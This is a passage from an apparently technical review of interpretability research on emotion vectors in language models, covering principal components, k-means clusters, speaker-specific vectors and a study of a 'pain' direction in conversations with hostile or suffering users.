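| Model | First component's share of variance | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
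|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The first component tracks valence about equally well in every model, but it accounts for less of the variance in the larger ones. Hollowell had predicted the opposite before collecting the data. The larger models spread the differences between emotions over more directions, equivalent to about 8.4 equally important directions in the 27B base model and 6.9 in the 2B. Hollowell has not identified what the extra directions represent, so they could represent who caused the event. Model size may not be the reason for the extra directions, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27B model from scratch.

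Instruction tuning changes little. At the main layer, no measure moved by more than the threshold Hollowell had set in advance, although some of those thresholds were generous. The arousal figures are again fragile. In the 2B base model, the correlation rises from 0.50 at layer 17 to 0.66 at layer 18, an increase almost as large as the difference between the 2B and 27B base models.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben et al., 2026) tested two newer open models with the same 171 words and a smaller set of stories. The valence correlation peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Hollowell reports that their arousal correlations peaked at 0.17–0.21 with one collection of stories and at 0.41–0.45 with another. If changing the stories can double the arousal correlation, the mix of culprits and accidents in them could also affect how the emotion vectors are arranged.

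Jeong studied twelve small models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of six families. Jeong built vectors for 20 emotions and a neutral category from short third-person passages, measured how dissimilar every pair of vectors was within each model, and checked whether different models ranked the pairs in the same order. In five of the families, the rank correlations between models were 0.74 to 0.92. The correlation between Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 was 0.81, even though they lie at opposite extremes on Jeong's tests of compliance.

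The exception was the base version of Gemma-3 1B, which correlated with every other model at only about 0.20. Its activations have an average similarity of 0.997, well above Jeong's limit for a reliable comparison. The vectors also depend heavily on the method used to extract them. In Mistral 7B, vectors from passages the model reads barely resemble vectors from texts it writes (0.09), and in Llama 3.1 8B they resemble them only somewhat (0.36). Even storing the model's numbers at lower precision reduced the agreement to 0.22 and 0.53.

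Jeong's results show that models share an arrangement, but not what organises it. The choice of layer also favours emotion, because for each model Jeong used the layer at which the vectors for the 21 categories were least alike. The source might be more prominent at a different layer.

Much of the agreement between models may come from the stories used to make the vectors. Hollowell fitted a rotation from one Gemma model's vectors to another's, using four fifths of the emotions, and tested it on the rest. Across all 15 pairs of models, the rotation placed the held-out emotion nearest its counterpart in 2,564 of 2,565 cases. But in a harder test, where the two sets of vectors came from stories on different topics, comparing the words in the stories matched 88% of the emotions correctly, which was as good as the fitted rotations. Stories for "afraid" mention racing hearts and shaking hands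 whatever the topic, and a model can pick up on those words without understanding the events.

The arrangement extends beyond invented stories. Hollowell chose 723 documents from public collections of text and chat logs because they activated the vectors strongly. Hollowell then measured how the vectors' scores rose and fell together from token to token, and this pattern correlated at 0.91 with the vectors' cosine similarities.

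In an older approach that did not use activations, Zhao and colleagues (2024) arranged emotions in a hierarchy using the probabilities that models assigned to emotion words in their output. Such a hierarchy can show that a model treats some emotions as closely related, but it does not include the source of the event.

### Do any clusters follow blame?

Valence may lead overall while the source organises the unpleasant emotions, as it did among the people in Ellsworth and Smith's research. The clusters offer a rough check. Sofroniew and colleagues grouped their vectors with k-means, which divides vectors into a chosen number of clusters so that each lies close to the average of its own cluster. They chose ten, and Claude named them:

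| Cluster and number of words | Members |
|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy (20) | happy, joyful, excited, thrilled, optimistic and 15 others |
| Peaceful Contentment (9) | calm, serene, relaxed, peaceful, safe and 4 others |
| Compassionate Gratitude (15) | grateful, thankful, loving, kind, sympathetic, hopeful, relieved and 8 others |
| Competitive Pride (9) | proud, triumphant, smug, self-confident, valiant, greedy, vindictive, vengeful, spiteful |
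| Playful Amusement (2) | playful, amused |
| Depleted Disengagement (15) | bored, tired, lazy, listless, depressed, resigned, sullen and 8 others |
| Vigilant Suspicion (3) | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
| Hostile Anger (25) | angry, furious, hostile, hateful, contemptuous, insulted, offended, outraged, resentful, frustrated, impatient, stubborn and 13 others |
| Fear and Overwhelm (41) | afraid, terrified, anxious, nervous, shocked, amazed, disgusted, embarrassed, mortified, self-conscious and 31 others |
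| Despair and Shame (32) | sad, grief-stricken, lonely, guilty, ashamed, remorseful, sorry, humiliated, hurt, jealous, envious, bitter and 20 others |

If the unpleasant emotions were grouped by blame, words for being wronged should form one cluster, words for being at fault should form another, and grief should belong to neither. The Hostile Anger cluster partly fits this pattern, since it contains "insulted", "offended" and "outraged" and no words for guilt. But it also contains "stubborn", "grumpy" and "impatient", which don't imply that anyone is to blame, and it lacks several words that do. The table below compares where such words fall in Claude and in Hollowell's replication with Gemma 2 27B.

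| Words | Cluster in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cluster in Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| insulted, offended, outraged, indignant | Hostile Anger | Hostile Anger |
| resentful | Hostile Anger | Guilt and Self-Reproach |
| vengeful, vindictive, spiteful | Competitive Pride | Contemptuous Vigilance |
| humiliated, jealous | Despair and Shame | Guilt and Self-Reproach |
| guilty, ashamed, remorseful, regretful, sorry, self-critical | Despair and Shame | Guilt and Self-Reproach |
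| embarrassed, mortified, self-conscious | Fear and Overwhelm | Guilt and Self-Reproach |
| sad, grief-stricken, heartbroken | Despair and Shame | Low Mood and Depletion |
| afraid, terrified | Fear and Overwhelm | Fear and Overwhelm |

In Claude, guilt is in the same cluster as grief, although people typically blame themselves when they feel guilt and circumstances when they feel grief. Revenge is in a cluster with pride and triumph, perhaps because all three involve getting the better of someone. The words for being wronged are in three different clusters.

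Gemma comes closer to a division by source. Its Guilt and Self-Reproach cluster contains all nine words for finding fault with oneself, and grief is outside it. But the cluster's other five words are "bitter", "envious", "humiliated", "jealous" and "resentful", and a resentful person blames somebody else. The 14 words may all involve a painful comparison with other people or with one's own standards.

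Threats from other people don't form a stable group either. Claude's three-word Vigilant Suspicion cluster is the best candidate, but "afraid" and "terrified" are instead in a large cluster with "shocked" and "amazed", which fits the finding that fear depends little on who causes it. In Gemma, one of the three Vigilant Suspicion words, "paranoid", is grouped with fear, and the other two are grouped with contempt.

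It would be a mistake to put too much weight on any one boundary, because k-means starts from random points and its clusters vary from run to run. Hollowell repeated it 50 times on the same Gemma vectors. The runs agreed with one another at 0.69 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means chance agreement. They agreed with Claude's clusters at 0.66, so the two models differ barely more than two runs on one model do. The core members of the anger, fear and joy clusters stay together across runs, but Hollowell considers some boundaries soft, including the one between guilt and low mood.

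Two other findings suggest that the vectors carry some information about people and fault. In Hollowell's six models, instruction tuning shifts the vectors for "regretful", "guilty" and "remorseful" unusually far on the map of the first two components at every model size. In the 27B model, "vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful" move furthest of all. Training a model to be an assistant could plausibly affect how it represents fault. But Hollowell found no detectable effect when testing whether moral emotions such as guilt and shame move further than others. The test included only seven such words, so it could have missed even a large effect.

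Hollowell also found that, in public text, 36 of the 171 emotion vectors respond most strongly to a digit inside a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name in a chat log. All 36 emotions, including "embarrassed", "humiliated" and "outraged", concern how one person relates to another or appears to them. Hollowell warns that the placeholders may simply cause odd activations. A strong response at a name also would not show whether that person had caused the event, suffered from it or merely been present.

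### Could another component carry the source?

The second component seems to reflect arousal rather than blame, although the two overlap among unpleasant emotions. In Gemma, "outraged" and "indignant" are near its activated end, and "depressed" and "nostalgic" are near the other. Someone who is outraged usually blames someone, while someone who is depressed often does not, so those four words fit a scale of blame as well as a scale of arousal. "Playful" favours arousal because it lies at the same end as "outraged" but involves no blame. An analysis of unpleasant emotions alone would have no such word to tell the two readings apart.

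There is no comparable evidence for the third component, which accounts for 11.6% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, nearly as much as the second. Russell and Mehrabian's ratings also include dominance, which measures how much in control a person feels. Sofroniew and colleagues compared their components only with pleasure and arousal. Hollowell did the same and proposed testing dominance in future work.

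Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, may have found such an axis. They took neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express different emotions, and averaged the activations of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral over each sentence. They then used a method closely related to principal component analysis to find the main directions of difference. The emotions kept similar directions in human-written text in several languages. Hollowell describes the leading components as resembling valence and dominance. That reading is qualitative, since it comes from ranking the emotions along each component and judging what the order has in common, without measuring a correlation with human ratings.

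Reichman and colleagues define dominance as reflecting "control or agency", but it concerns how powerful the person feeling the emotion feels, not who caused the event. The insult and the threat in the opening example share a source, but a person would probably feel weaker when threatened than when insulted. A dominance axis would therefore separate the two and place the threat nearer to the flooding storm. If dominance were a model's second most important axis, that would be slight evidence against grouping by source.

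The design also makes any effect of the source hard to detect. When a model rewrites one neutral sentence as angry, sad and joyful, the event can stay the same while the tone changes. Reichman and colleagues chose such sentences so that emotion would be the main systematic difference between them. A strong effect of the source could therefore exist in the same models without appearing in these components.

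### Why averaging hides the source

In all these studies, valence is the leading axis when each data point represents an emotion word. This holds for models from several developers, before and after instruction tuning, and with word lists of different lengths. Valence might not lead if each data point were a single event, because an emotion vector is an average over many events with different sources.

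Averaging can hide large differences between individual stories. For example, suppose a story's activation has one coordinate for pleasantness, which is +1 or −1, and one for the source, which is +5 if another person is to blame and −5 if nobody is. If all four combinations are equally common, the variance across individual stories is 1 for pleasantness and 25 for the source, so the source explains 25/26, or 96%, of the total variance.

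Next, average the stories for each emotion. Half of the pleasant emotions and half of the unpleasant ones have a culprit in 55% of their stories, and the rest have one in 45%. Their averages on the source coordinate are 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5 and, for the others, −0.5. The variance due to the source has dropped from 25 to 0.25. The variance due to pleasantness is still 1, because all the stories for one emotion are equally pleasant. The source now explains only 0.25/1.25 = 20%, and the first component is pleasantness:

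| Share of stories with a culprit | Variance explained by source among individual stories | Variance explained by source among emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every emotion | 96% | 0% |
| 55% for half, 45% for half | 96% | 20% |
| 90% for half, 10% for half | 96% | 94% |

The published maps make the combination in the last row unlikely. If the source had a very large effect on activations, and emotions also differed sharply in how often their stories had a culprit, the source should have dominated the emotion vectors too. The exception would be if blame and unpleasantness go together so closely in the stories that the first component contains both, which is a real possibility because pleasant stories rarely have anyone to blame.

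Using the same topics for every emotion further reduces the differences between emotions. Some of the topics Sofroniew and colleagues chose, such as a delayed flight or an accusation of plagiarism, already suggest a source. Whatever a topic contributes regardless of the emotion is present in every emotion's average, so subtracting the mean over all emotions removes it.

However, the plots can make the source differ between emotions. One topic is a neighbour's tree falling on someone's property, which could easily be an accident, but in the angry version the narrator had asked the neighbour three times to trim it. Another is a tenant receiving an eviction notice, and in the guilty version the tenant had promised to clear out piles of old newspapers and then added to them. Five stories for each of twelve emotions are public. In all five guilty stories the characters blame themselves for something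 they did or failed to do, and in at least four of the five angry ones the characters are angry at someone else.

These samples are tiny, but they suggest that averaging in this design could hide a strong grouping by source, while its plots could make anger and guilt look further apart than the emotions alone would.

The choice of words also affects the analysis, because each extra synonym gives its emotion more weight. In Gemma, "afraid" has a similarity of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.983 with "frightened", so the 171 vectors represent far fewer than 171 distinct emotions. English has many words for degrees of fear and joy but no separate words for fear of a person and fear of a storm, so a list of emotion words cannot give that difference any weight.

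Researchers could repeat the analysis with only the unpleasant emotions, using the vectors Hollowell has published. This would remove the contrast between joy and misery, which may be masking smaller differences. To separate source from emotion, they would have to go back to individual stories. Hollowell has also released the instructions for generating these, so a team could produce a new set, have people label who or what causes the trouble in each story, and compare the activations before averaging. Stories in which someone is angry at the weather or frightened of a friend would be the most informative, and the team would probably have to ask Claude for them specifically.

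## Whose emotion is represented: the current speaker, the other speaker or a character

A user who insults an assistant is the source of the assistant's trouble and also the bearer of an emotion, probably anger. If a model's activations for hostile messages resemble one another, the model may be grouping the messages by who caused the trouble. But the resemblance may also come only from the fact that all these users are angry. These invented messages separate the two:

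| Source of the assistant's trouble | The user is angry | The user is calm |
|---|---|---|
| The user | "I'm sick of you, so I'm deleting you tonight!" | "I have set your deletion for tonight." |
| A third party | "Those idiots at the data centre are deleting you tonight!" | "The data centre has set your deletion for tonight." |

A model that groups messages by source would put those in each row together, while one that groups them by the user's anger would put those in each column together. Comparing only furious users with calm reports of other people's actions would not show which grouping the model uses. Interpreting such an experiment also requires knowing whose emotion an emotion vector represents.

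### From the user's message to the assistant's reply

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one they expected in the reply. In one, for example, the user is nervous about AI, and in another complains that the last response was useless. They applied the emotion vectors from their stories at the punctuation near the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant". The scores at these two points barely correlated (0.11). In all eight cases, the "loving" vector was much more active at the colon, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

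The researchers then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply. Scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average scores over the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the user's punctuation. The same vector can therefore reflect the user's anger and then, a few tokens later, the tone of the coming reply. The claim about who caused an event concerns the assistant's reaction, so the colon is the better place to test it. An average over the whole conversation would mix the user's emotions with the assistant's.

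A vector doesn't always reflect what the user feels, even on the user's own words. In the painkiller example from the opening section, the user reports feeling great, but the "terrified" vector responds to the dangerous dose while the model is still processing the user's message, though not in the early layers. Nobody has expressed fear at that point, so Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the response to the model's assessment of the situation. In a related test, where the user takes the drug for back pain, they found that "afraid" rises and "calm" falls at the colon as the dose increases.

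A high fear score on a user's message could mean that the user is afraid, that the user is in danger, or that the user is threatening the assistant. A group of "frightening" messages could contain all three kinds, although the user threatens the assistant only in the last.

### Separate vectors for the two speakers

To separate the parties, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant on the same 100 topics as the stories, with 6 to 10 exchanges in each. They gave each speaker an emotion at random, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. This crosses the two speakers' emotions in the way that a test of the claim would have to cross source and emotion. The researchers then built four kinds of vector, depending on whose emotion they averaged over and whose turns they took the activations from:

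| Whose emotion | On the user's turns | On the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's | Other speaker | Present speaker |

They compared the vectors for all 171 emotions, by default at the layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. For a given emotion, the two present-speaker vectors were highly similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors. But present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities close to 0, so the direction for the present speaker's anger, for example, is almost unrelated to the direction for the other speaker's anger.

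The story vectors lie closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker vectors. On the 12 test messages described earlier, scores from the story vectors accounted for 66% of the variance in scores from the present-speaker vectors on average, though the match was much weaker for "calm" and "loving". The emotions are also arranged in much the same way within the present-speaker and other-speaker sets, so the model appears to represent the same arrangement twice, in different directions.

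Neither copy is specific to the user or the assistant. The researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names and presented the dialogues both as plain transcripts and as stories told by the assistant. Both versions produced vectors highly similar to the originals. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes a similar pattern in how models track things mentioned in a conversation. One part of the activation holds items the current speaker mentioned earlier, so it holds the assistant's items during the assistant's turns and the user's items during the user's turns. The paper found no slot that always held one party's items, although information from the user seemed to persist further into later turns.

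The similarity test from the second section can't show whether the division between speakers comes before the division between emotions. Vectors for the same emotion in different speakers have a similarity near 0, but the average similarity between different emotions in the same speaker is also almost 0, because the researchers subtracted the mean over 171 emotions. Even a clear result would be about who has the emotion rather than who caused it, since the researchers did not control who or what had caused each emotion.

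### Where the speaker's role might be represented

The model could still represent the difference between users and assistants, even though their emotion vectors match closely. If the researchers subtracted the mean over emotions separately for each party's turns, in line with their recipe for stories, they removed whatever that party's turns have in common, just as subtracting each source's own mean removed the source in the worked example. The two anger vectors could then match perfectly even if the speaker's role made the largest difference to the model's activations. The recipe's clean-up step could also remove the role. Its neutral transcripts were conversations between a human and an assistant, so the main directions of variation in them may include the difference between the speakers.

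Other research suggests that models do represent the role separately. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examined 25 chat models and found that some represent their own messages as distinct from the user's and the system's, while 12 do not. The chat template's formatting doesn't fully explain this, because two of the models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, make the distinction without it.

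*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's replies to emotional messages from users when it answered as the assistant, played an assigned persona and wrote a story character. The comparison used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant, but the story characters lacked it. An angry assistant and an angry character could therefore share an anger vector and still differ in features that mark who is speaking.

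Shared vocabulary may explain part of the match too, since angry people and angry assistants use many of the same words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how well words alone could identify the emotion in stories written to the instructions of Sofroniew and colleagues. It represented each story as the average of fixed word vectors, which don't change with context. On new topics, this method identified the correct emotion out of 12 in 41–51% of cases, against 8.3% for random guessing, even though the instructions forbade naming the emotion.

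The emotion vectors therefore don't group mainly by role, but the activations researchers build them from might, just as they might group mainly by source.

### One speaker's anger and the other's apology

The separation between speakers is not complete. Some other-speaker vectors resemble present-speaker vectors for a *different* emotion, often one that would make sense as a reaction. Sofroniew and colleagues list the closest matches for six emotions, of which these are the top three:

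| Emotion of the other speaker | Closest present-speaker vectors |
|---|---|
| Angry | sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) |
| Afraid | valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) |
| Nervous | impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.32), irritated (0.30) |
| Loving | grief-stricken (0.30), heartbroken (0.26), overwhelmed (0.23) |
| Proud | amazed (0.29), surprised (0.29), thankful (0.27) |
| Happy | astonished (0.30), disgusted (0.29), horrified (0.27) |

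These similarities are modest. At a similarity of 0.36, the "sorry" direction accounts for only about 13% of the squared length of the vector for an angry partner. Some of the matches, such as disgust and horror at someone's happiness, are also hard to explain as reactions.

The researchers then added the vectors to the model's activations as it answered the greeting "Hi, Claude." With the vector for an angry partner, the model apologised and said it understood that the user was upset. With the one for a nervous partner, it told the user not to worry. The present-speaker vectors made the model express the emotion as its own. For example, the "desperate" vector produced a plea to get to a sick son's school. Several of the published replies make little sense, though. With the vector for a calm partner, for example, the model complained about people who say they are "just friends".

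Across all the emotions, when one speaker's emotion was more agitated, the other's tended to be calmer (a correlation of −0.47). The pleasantness of the two speakers' emotions was almost uncorrelated (0.07), so the pleasantness of a user's emotion is a poor guide to how pleasant the assistant's will be.

The link from anger to guilt matters most for the claim about sources. Guilt normally involves blaming oneself, as it did for Ellsworth and Smith's students. The vector for an angry partner may therefore represent both the partner's anger and the idea that the partner blames the present speaker, which would mix the bearer of the emotion with its source. That would be unsurprising if many of the angry humans in the dialogues were angry at the assistant. A test could apply the vector to users who are just as angry, but at a landlord instead of the assistant. A sharp drop in the score would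 suggest that the vector depends on whom the user blames, while an unchanged score would suggest that it mainly reflects the user's anger.

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that the dialogues may have created some of these links. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, and it may have followed the instructions better when the two assigned emotions made a natural pair, such as an angry human and a sorry assistant. If so, the random assignment was less effective than it looks. They add that such a bias could still reflect the reactions the model predicts.

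### No lasting record of anyone's emotion

The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at each token, so they can switch from one party's emotions to another's. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, when Claude writes a story, the vectors represent the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's own at the end.

The model can still recover a person's emotion when a later word refers to that person. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts in which two people have different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. At a word that refers to one of them, such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion is weak in the early layers and strengthens in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stays weak.

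*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a mechanism that could link an emotion to the person who feels it. When a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, models attach matching vectors, which act as tags, to each shape and its colour. Feng and Steinhardt found these tags in every sufficiently large model from the two families they studied. If emotions work the same way, a model reading "Anna is angry with Ben" would attach matching tags to Anna and the anger. But these tags would identify only who is angry, and the model would need another link to represent Ben as the source of the anger.

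Context can also carry over without any mention of a person. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages that describe the same anniversary party after the user says their marriage has been going well in one message and badly in the other. In the late layers, the "happy" vector stayed higher for the good marriage throughout the description of the party, and the difference was very large at the colon.

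The researchers also searched directly for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion. They trained a classifier on dialogues that each began with a description of how a speaker felt. The speaker then expressed the emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The classifier had to choose among 15 emotions, so chance was 6.7%:

| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
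| Hides it | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

The classifier did not carry over to ordinary documents, which weakens these results as evidence of a lasting record. Its responses there were very weak, and even the passages with the strongest responses contained little discernible emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They conclude that any lasting record either has a form that a simple linear probe would miss or remains at earlier tokens, where the model can look it up through attention, its mechanism for drawing on preceding text.

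Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found that a text's initial emotional tone remains detectable for hundreds of tokens in Qwen3 and LLaMA models. This is compatible with the failed search, because their probes were small two-layer networks, which can detect patterns that a single direction cannot. An emotional tone can also persist without the model representing whose emotion it was.

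### How a user's emotion changes in the reply

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, studied how users' emotions carry over into the replies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They trained probes to identify the emotion in short descriptions of personal experiences, using 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions from a public collection. The best probe, at layer 11 of 28, was right for 63.6% of new descriptions, compared with 10% by chance. A classifier that used only the words in the text reached 54.6%, so the model's processing added 9 percentage points.

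The researchers then had the model answer 20 opening messages for each emotion. At layer 11 they measured how closely each message and its reply aligned with a vector for the user's emotion, built by subtracting the average over all ten emotions. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies, and it fell in 77% of the 200 pairs. The changes differed widely between emotions:

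| User's emotion | Change in similarity from message to reply |
|---|---|
| Furious | −0.269 |
| Angry | −0.229 |
| Devastated | −0.166 |
| Afraid | −0.140 |
| Terrified | −0.135 |
| Anxious | −0.086 |
| Sad | −0.085 |
| Lonely | −0.077 |
| Hopeful | −0.017 |
| Grateful | +0.070 |

The pattern makes sense because a helpful reply to an angry person is usually not angry. Bollepally and colleagues add that training may have given the model a general preference for positive or neutral language. They also instructed the model to act as a medical assistant and answer in one or two sentences, which may have contributed.

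The model may still keep track of the user's anger despite the fall. For this comparison, the researchers ran the text of each reply through the model without the user's message, so the result describes the reply's own tone. While writing, the model gave the emotional words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words. If Llama has separate vectors for the other speaker's emotions, as Claude does, one of them could represent the user's anger during the reply, and a vector built from first-person accounts would miss it. Nobody has tested this in Llama-3.2-3B.

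The study provides even less evidence about the effect of who or what caused the event. In the examples that Bollepally and colleagues print, a stranger dents a car, a tornado passes through and a mother dies, but the model never causes the event. Anger may fall the most partly because the anger vector also reflects the presence of someone to blame, whom a comforting reply does not need to mention. Comparing users who attack the model with users who are suffering raises the same problem, because the two groups differ both in what they feel and in whom the event harms.

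## Conversations in which the user is hostile or suffering

Nobody appears to have published a crossed experiment that compares a model's activations for anger, fear and sadness while varying who caused the event, and no paper or forum post seems to state outright that models group emotional events by who caused them first. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), "sources" means the origins of the test material, not who caused the event.

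*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) includes 448 suitable conversations with eight assistants, each five turns long. In most, the user began with a neutral request and escalated through frustration and insults to sustained abuse, while the task stayed the same. In a smaller set, the user stayed frustrated but never became insulting. The researchers analysed the assistants' replies. Outsiders can't read the activations of some of these assistants, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but they could run the same messages through an open model.

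The closest evidence about activations comes from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026). It searched 25 openly available models for a direction that represents pain, then measured that direction in conversations where the user either attacks the model or describes their own suffering. The third version, from October 2026, adds several tests of what the direction responds to.

### How the pain direction is built

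Tagliabue and colleagues use "pain" broadly. They wrote 200 short sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. Five categories describe pain: bodily injury, grief, humiliation or exclusion, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion. The other five are controls, each of which shares something with pain without being painful: fear, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), bad states of the world such as taxes, harmless bodily sensations such as sunlight on the skin, and neutral statements. Each sentence ends with "I feel:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token, just before the model would fill in the feeling. Then they averaged and subtracted:

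pain direction = average over pain sentences − average over all control sentences

They then removed the main directions of variation among the controls from the result, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their emotion vectors. They also built directions for fear, negative emotion and sadness, but subtracted only the neutral sentences for these. This difference in baseline matters a great deal for the similarities discussed below.

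The procedure has two versions, one with a rigid sentence template (S1) and one with freer language (S2), and the "pain axis" score is the average of the two. The models come from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and have 2 to 72 billion parameters. On sentences not used to construct the direction, a random pain sentence scored higher than a random control sentence 91–100% of the time with S2 and 85–94% with S1. Base models did about as well as instruction-tuned ones, so the direction does not depend on assistant training.

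Nobody balanced these sentences by what caused the pain. Humiliation, exclusion and coercion all require another person, whereas sunlight and a train entering a station do not. The pain direction therefore probably contains some information about whether someone caused the pain, for the same reason an anger vector does. It may contain less than an anger vector because grief and injury often happen without anyone causing them.

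### Hostile and suffering users compared

The researchers then wrote 420 short conversations in 21 categories of 20. In eleven categories the user mistreats or pressures the model, for example by gaslighting it (making it doubt what it knows), repeatedly rejecting its work, insulting it or threatening to shut it down. In five the user suffers from physical pain, a psychological crisis, grief, abuse or the shock of witnessing harm. The remaining five are ordinary chats. In an interview with Nautilus, Cameron Berg described a typical case of repeated rejection, in which the user asks for something, calls the result horrible, demands another attempt and then calls the model incompetent.

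Tagliabue and colleagues measured each direction at the last token before the model's reply. They expressed the scores as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below that model's average over all 420 conversations. The table gives the averages over the 25 models, including a set of 60 kind messages from the third version:

| Conversation | Pain axis | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness |
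|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is hostile to the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| The user is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| Ordinary chat | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.32 |
| The user is kind to the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.36 |

Conversations with hostile users scored higher on the pain axis than conversations with suffering users in all 25 models, and higher than ordinary chats in 23. *'Disconcerting': Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models* (Lake, 2026) reports Berg's summary that the models seemed to respond strongly only to their own "pain".

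Fear and negative emotion show the opposite pattern, as Tagliabue and colleagues describe, but the differences are small. Fear is only 0.22 higher for suffering users than for hostile ones, and negative emotion only 0.06. Both directions are 0.90 to 1.12 higher in either kind of unpleasant conversation than in ordinary chats. They therefore mostly separate unpleasant conversations from ordinary ones, and differ little between users who are attacking the model and users who are suffering.

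This is evidence against the source-first claim, but only for these two directions. If the anger-and-disgust direction sorted events mainly by who caused them, a user's attack and a user's migraine should be far apart along it. But the researchers built the direction by subtracting neutral sentences, so it was bound to include much general unpleasantness, and a model could still sort events by source along unmeasured directions.

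The z-scores limit what the table can show, because they stretch every direction to the same spread. A direction that accounts for a tenth of the variation in the activations and one that accounts for a thousandth look equally important. The scores do show how much the three original groups matter *within* a direction. A z-score has a variance of 1, so on the pain axis the groups account for at least

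(11 × 0.43² + 5 × 0.60² + 5 × 0.35²) ÷ 21 ≈ 21%

of the variance on average. The same sum gives 18% for fear. Most of the variation on both is among conversations of the same group.

Hostile and suffering conversations also differ in topic, vocabulary and who is at the centre of the story. These differences have little to do with pain, but we would expect a model to separate the two groups because of them. Before any rescaling, the typical gap between the groups was 1.10 along S2 and still 0.49 along random directions, which have no particular meaning. The consistency of the result on the pain axis is therefore more impressive than the separation itself.

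### Differences among hostile messages

The user is the speaker who makes trouble in all eleven hostile categories. A model that cared mainly about the source should treat them alike. On the pain axis they differ widely:

| What the user does | Pain axis |
|---|---|
| Gaslights the model | +0.85 |
| Rejects its work repeatedly | +0.72 |
| Denies that it is a person | +0.64 |
| Shows anger and insults it | +0.64 |
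| Accuses it of moral failure | +0.48 |
| Threatens to shut it down | +0.23 |
| Is passive-aggressive | +0.08 |
| Demands tedious work | +0.05 |

The distance between tedious work and gaslighting is 0.80, not much less than the 1.03 between the average conversation with a hostile user and the average conversation with a suffering user.

Insults and shutdown threats are the most useful pair to compare because, like the insult and the threat in the opening example, they share a source but not an emotion. Insults score much higher on the pain axis, which Tagliabue and colleagues attribute to an insult being harm now, while a threat concerns harm to come. Shutdown threats score higher on the fear direction, at 0.70, but insults are close at 0.59. The insult score comes from a revised set of conversations, in which the researchers had reworded the hostile messages so that they could apply to anyone,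 not just an AI.

The rest of the data don't support taking that small difference in "fear" between insulting and threatening users as evidence of grouping by source. In the revised set, denying the model's personhood scored only 0.20 on fear and rude criticism only 0.10, although they come from the same user. Grieving users, with nobody attacking the model, scored 1.02 on one of the unpleasant comparison directions. The scores may instead reflect how unpleasant each message is, with insults strongly unpleasant and rude criticism only mildly so.

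A user who accuses the model of moral failure is being hostile, but is also claiming that the model caused harm. In appraisal terms, the model is then the source of the harm, and the right human comparison is guilt. These conversations scored high on pain, fear, negative emotion and bad states of the world all at once. Repeated rejection is similar, because the user blames the model for the failed work. The "hostile user" category therefore mixes problems the user causes with problems the user blames on the model.

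Hostile messages are hard to identify reliably. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compares two detectors on the same 1.5 million user turns, one based on a list of hostile expressions and the other on a moderation system. The two detectors agreed on only about 7% of the turns that at least one of them flagged. Two teams that used different detectors to select "hostile users" would therefore be studying largely different messages, and could easily reach different conclusions about how a model represents them.

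### Source, target or next speaker

Conversations with a hostile user differ from those with a suffering user in who causes the harm, who is harmed, what the conversation is about, and whether the key sentences begin with "you" or "I". Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that the content may explain part of the gap. The tests they added in the third version change fewer things at a time.

#### Kind words

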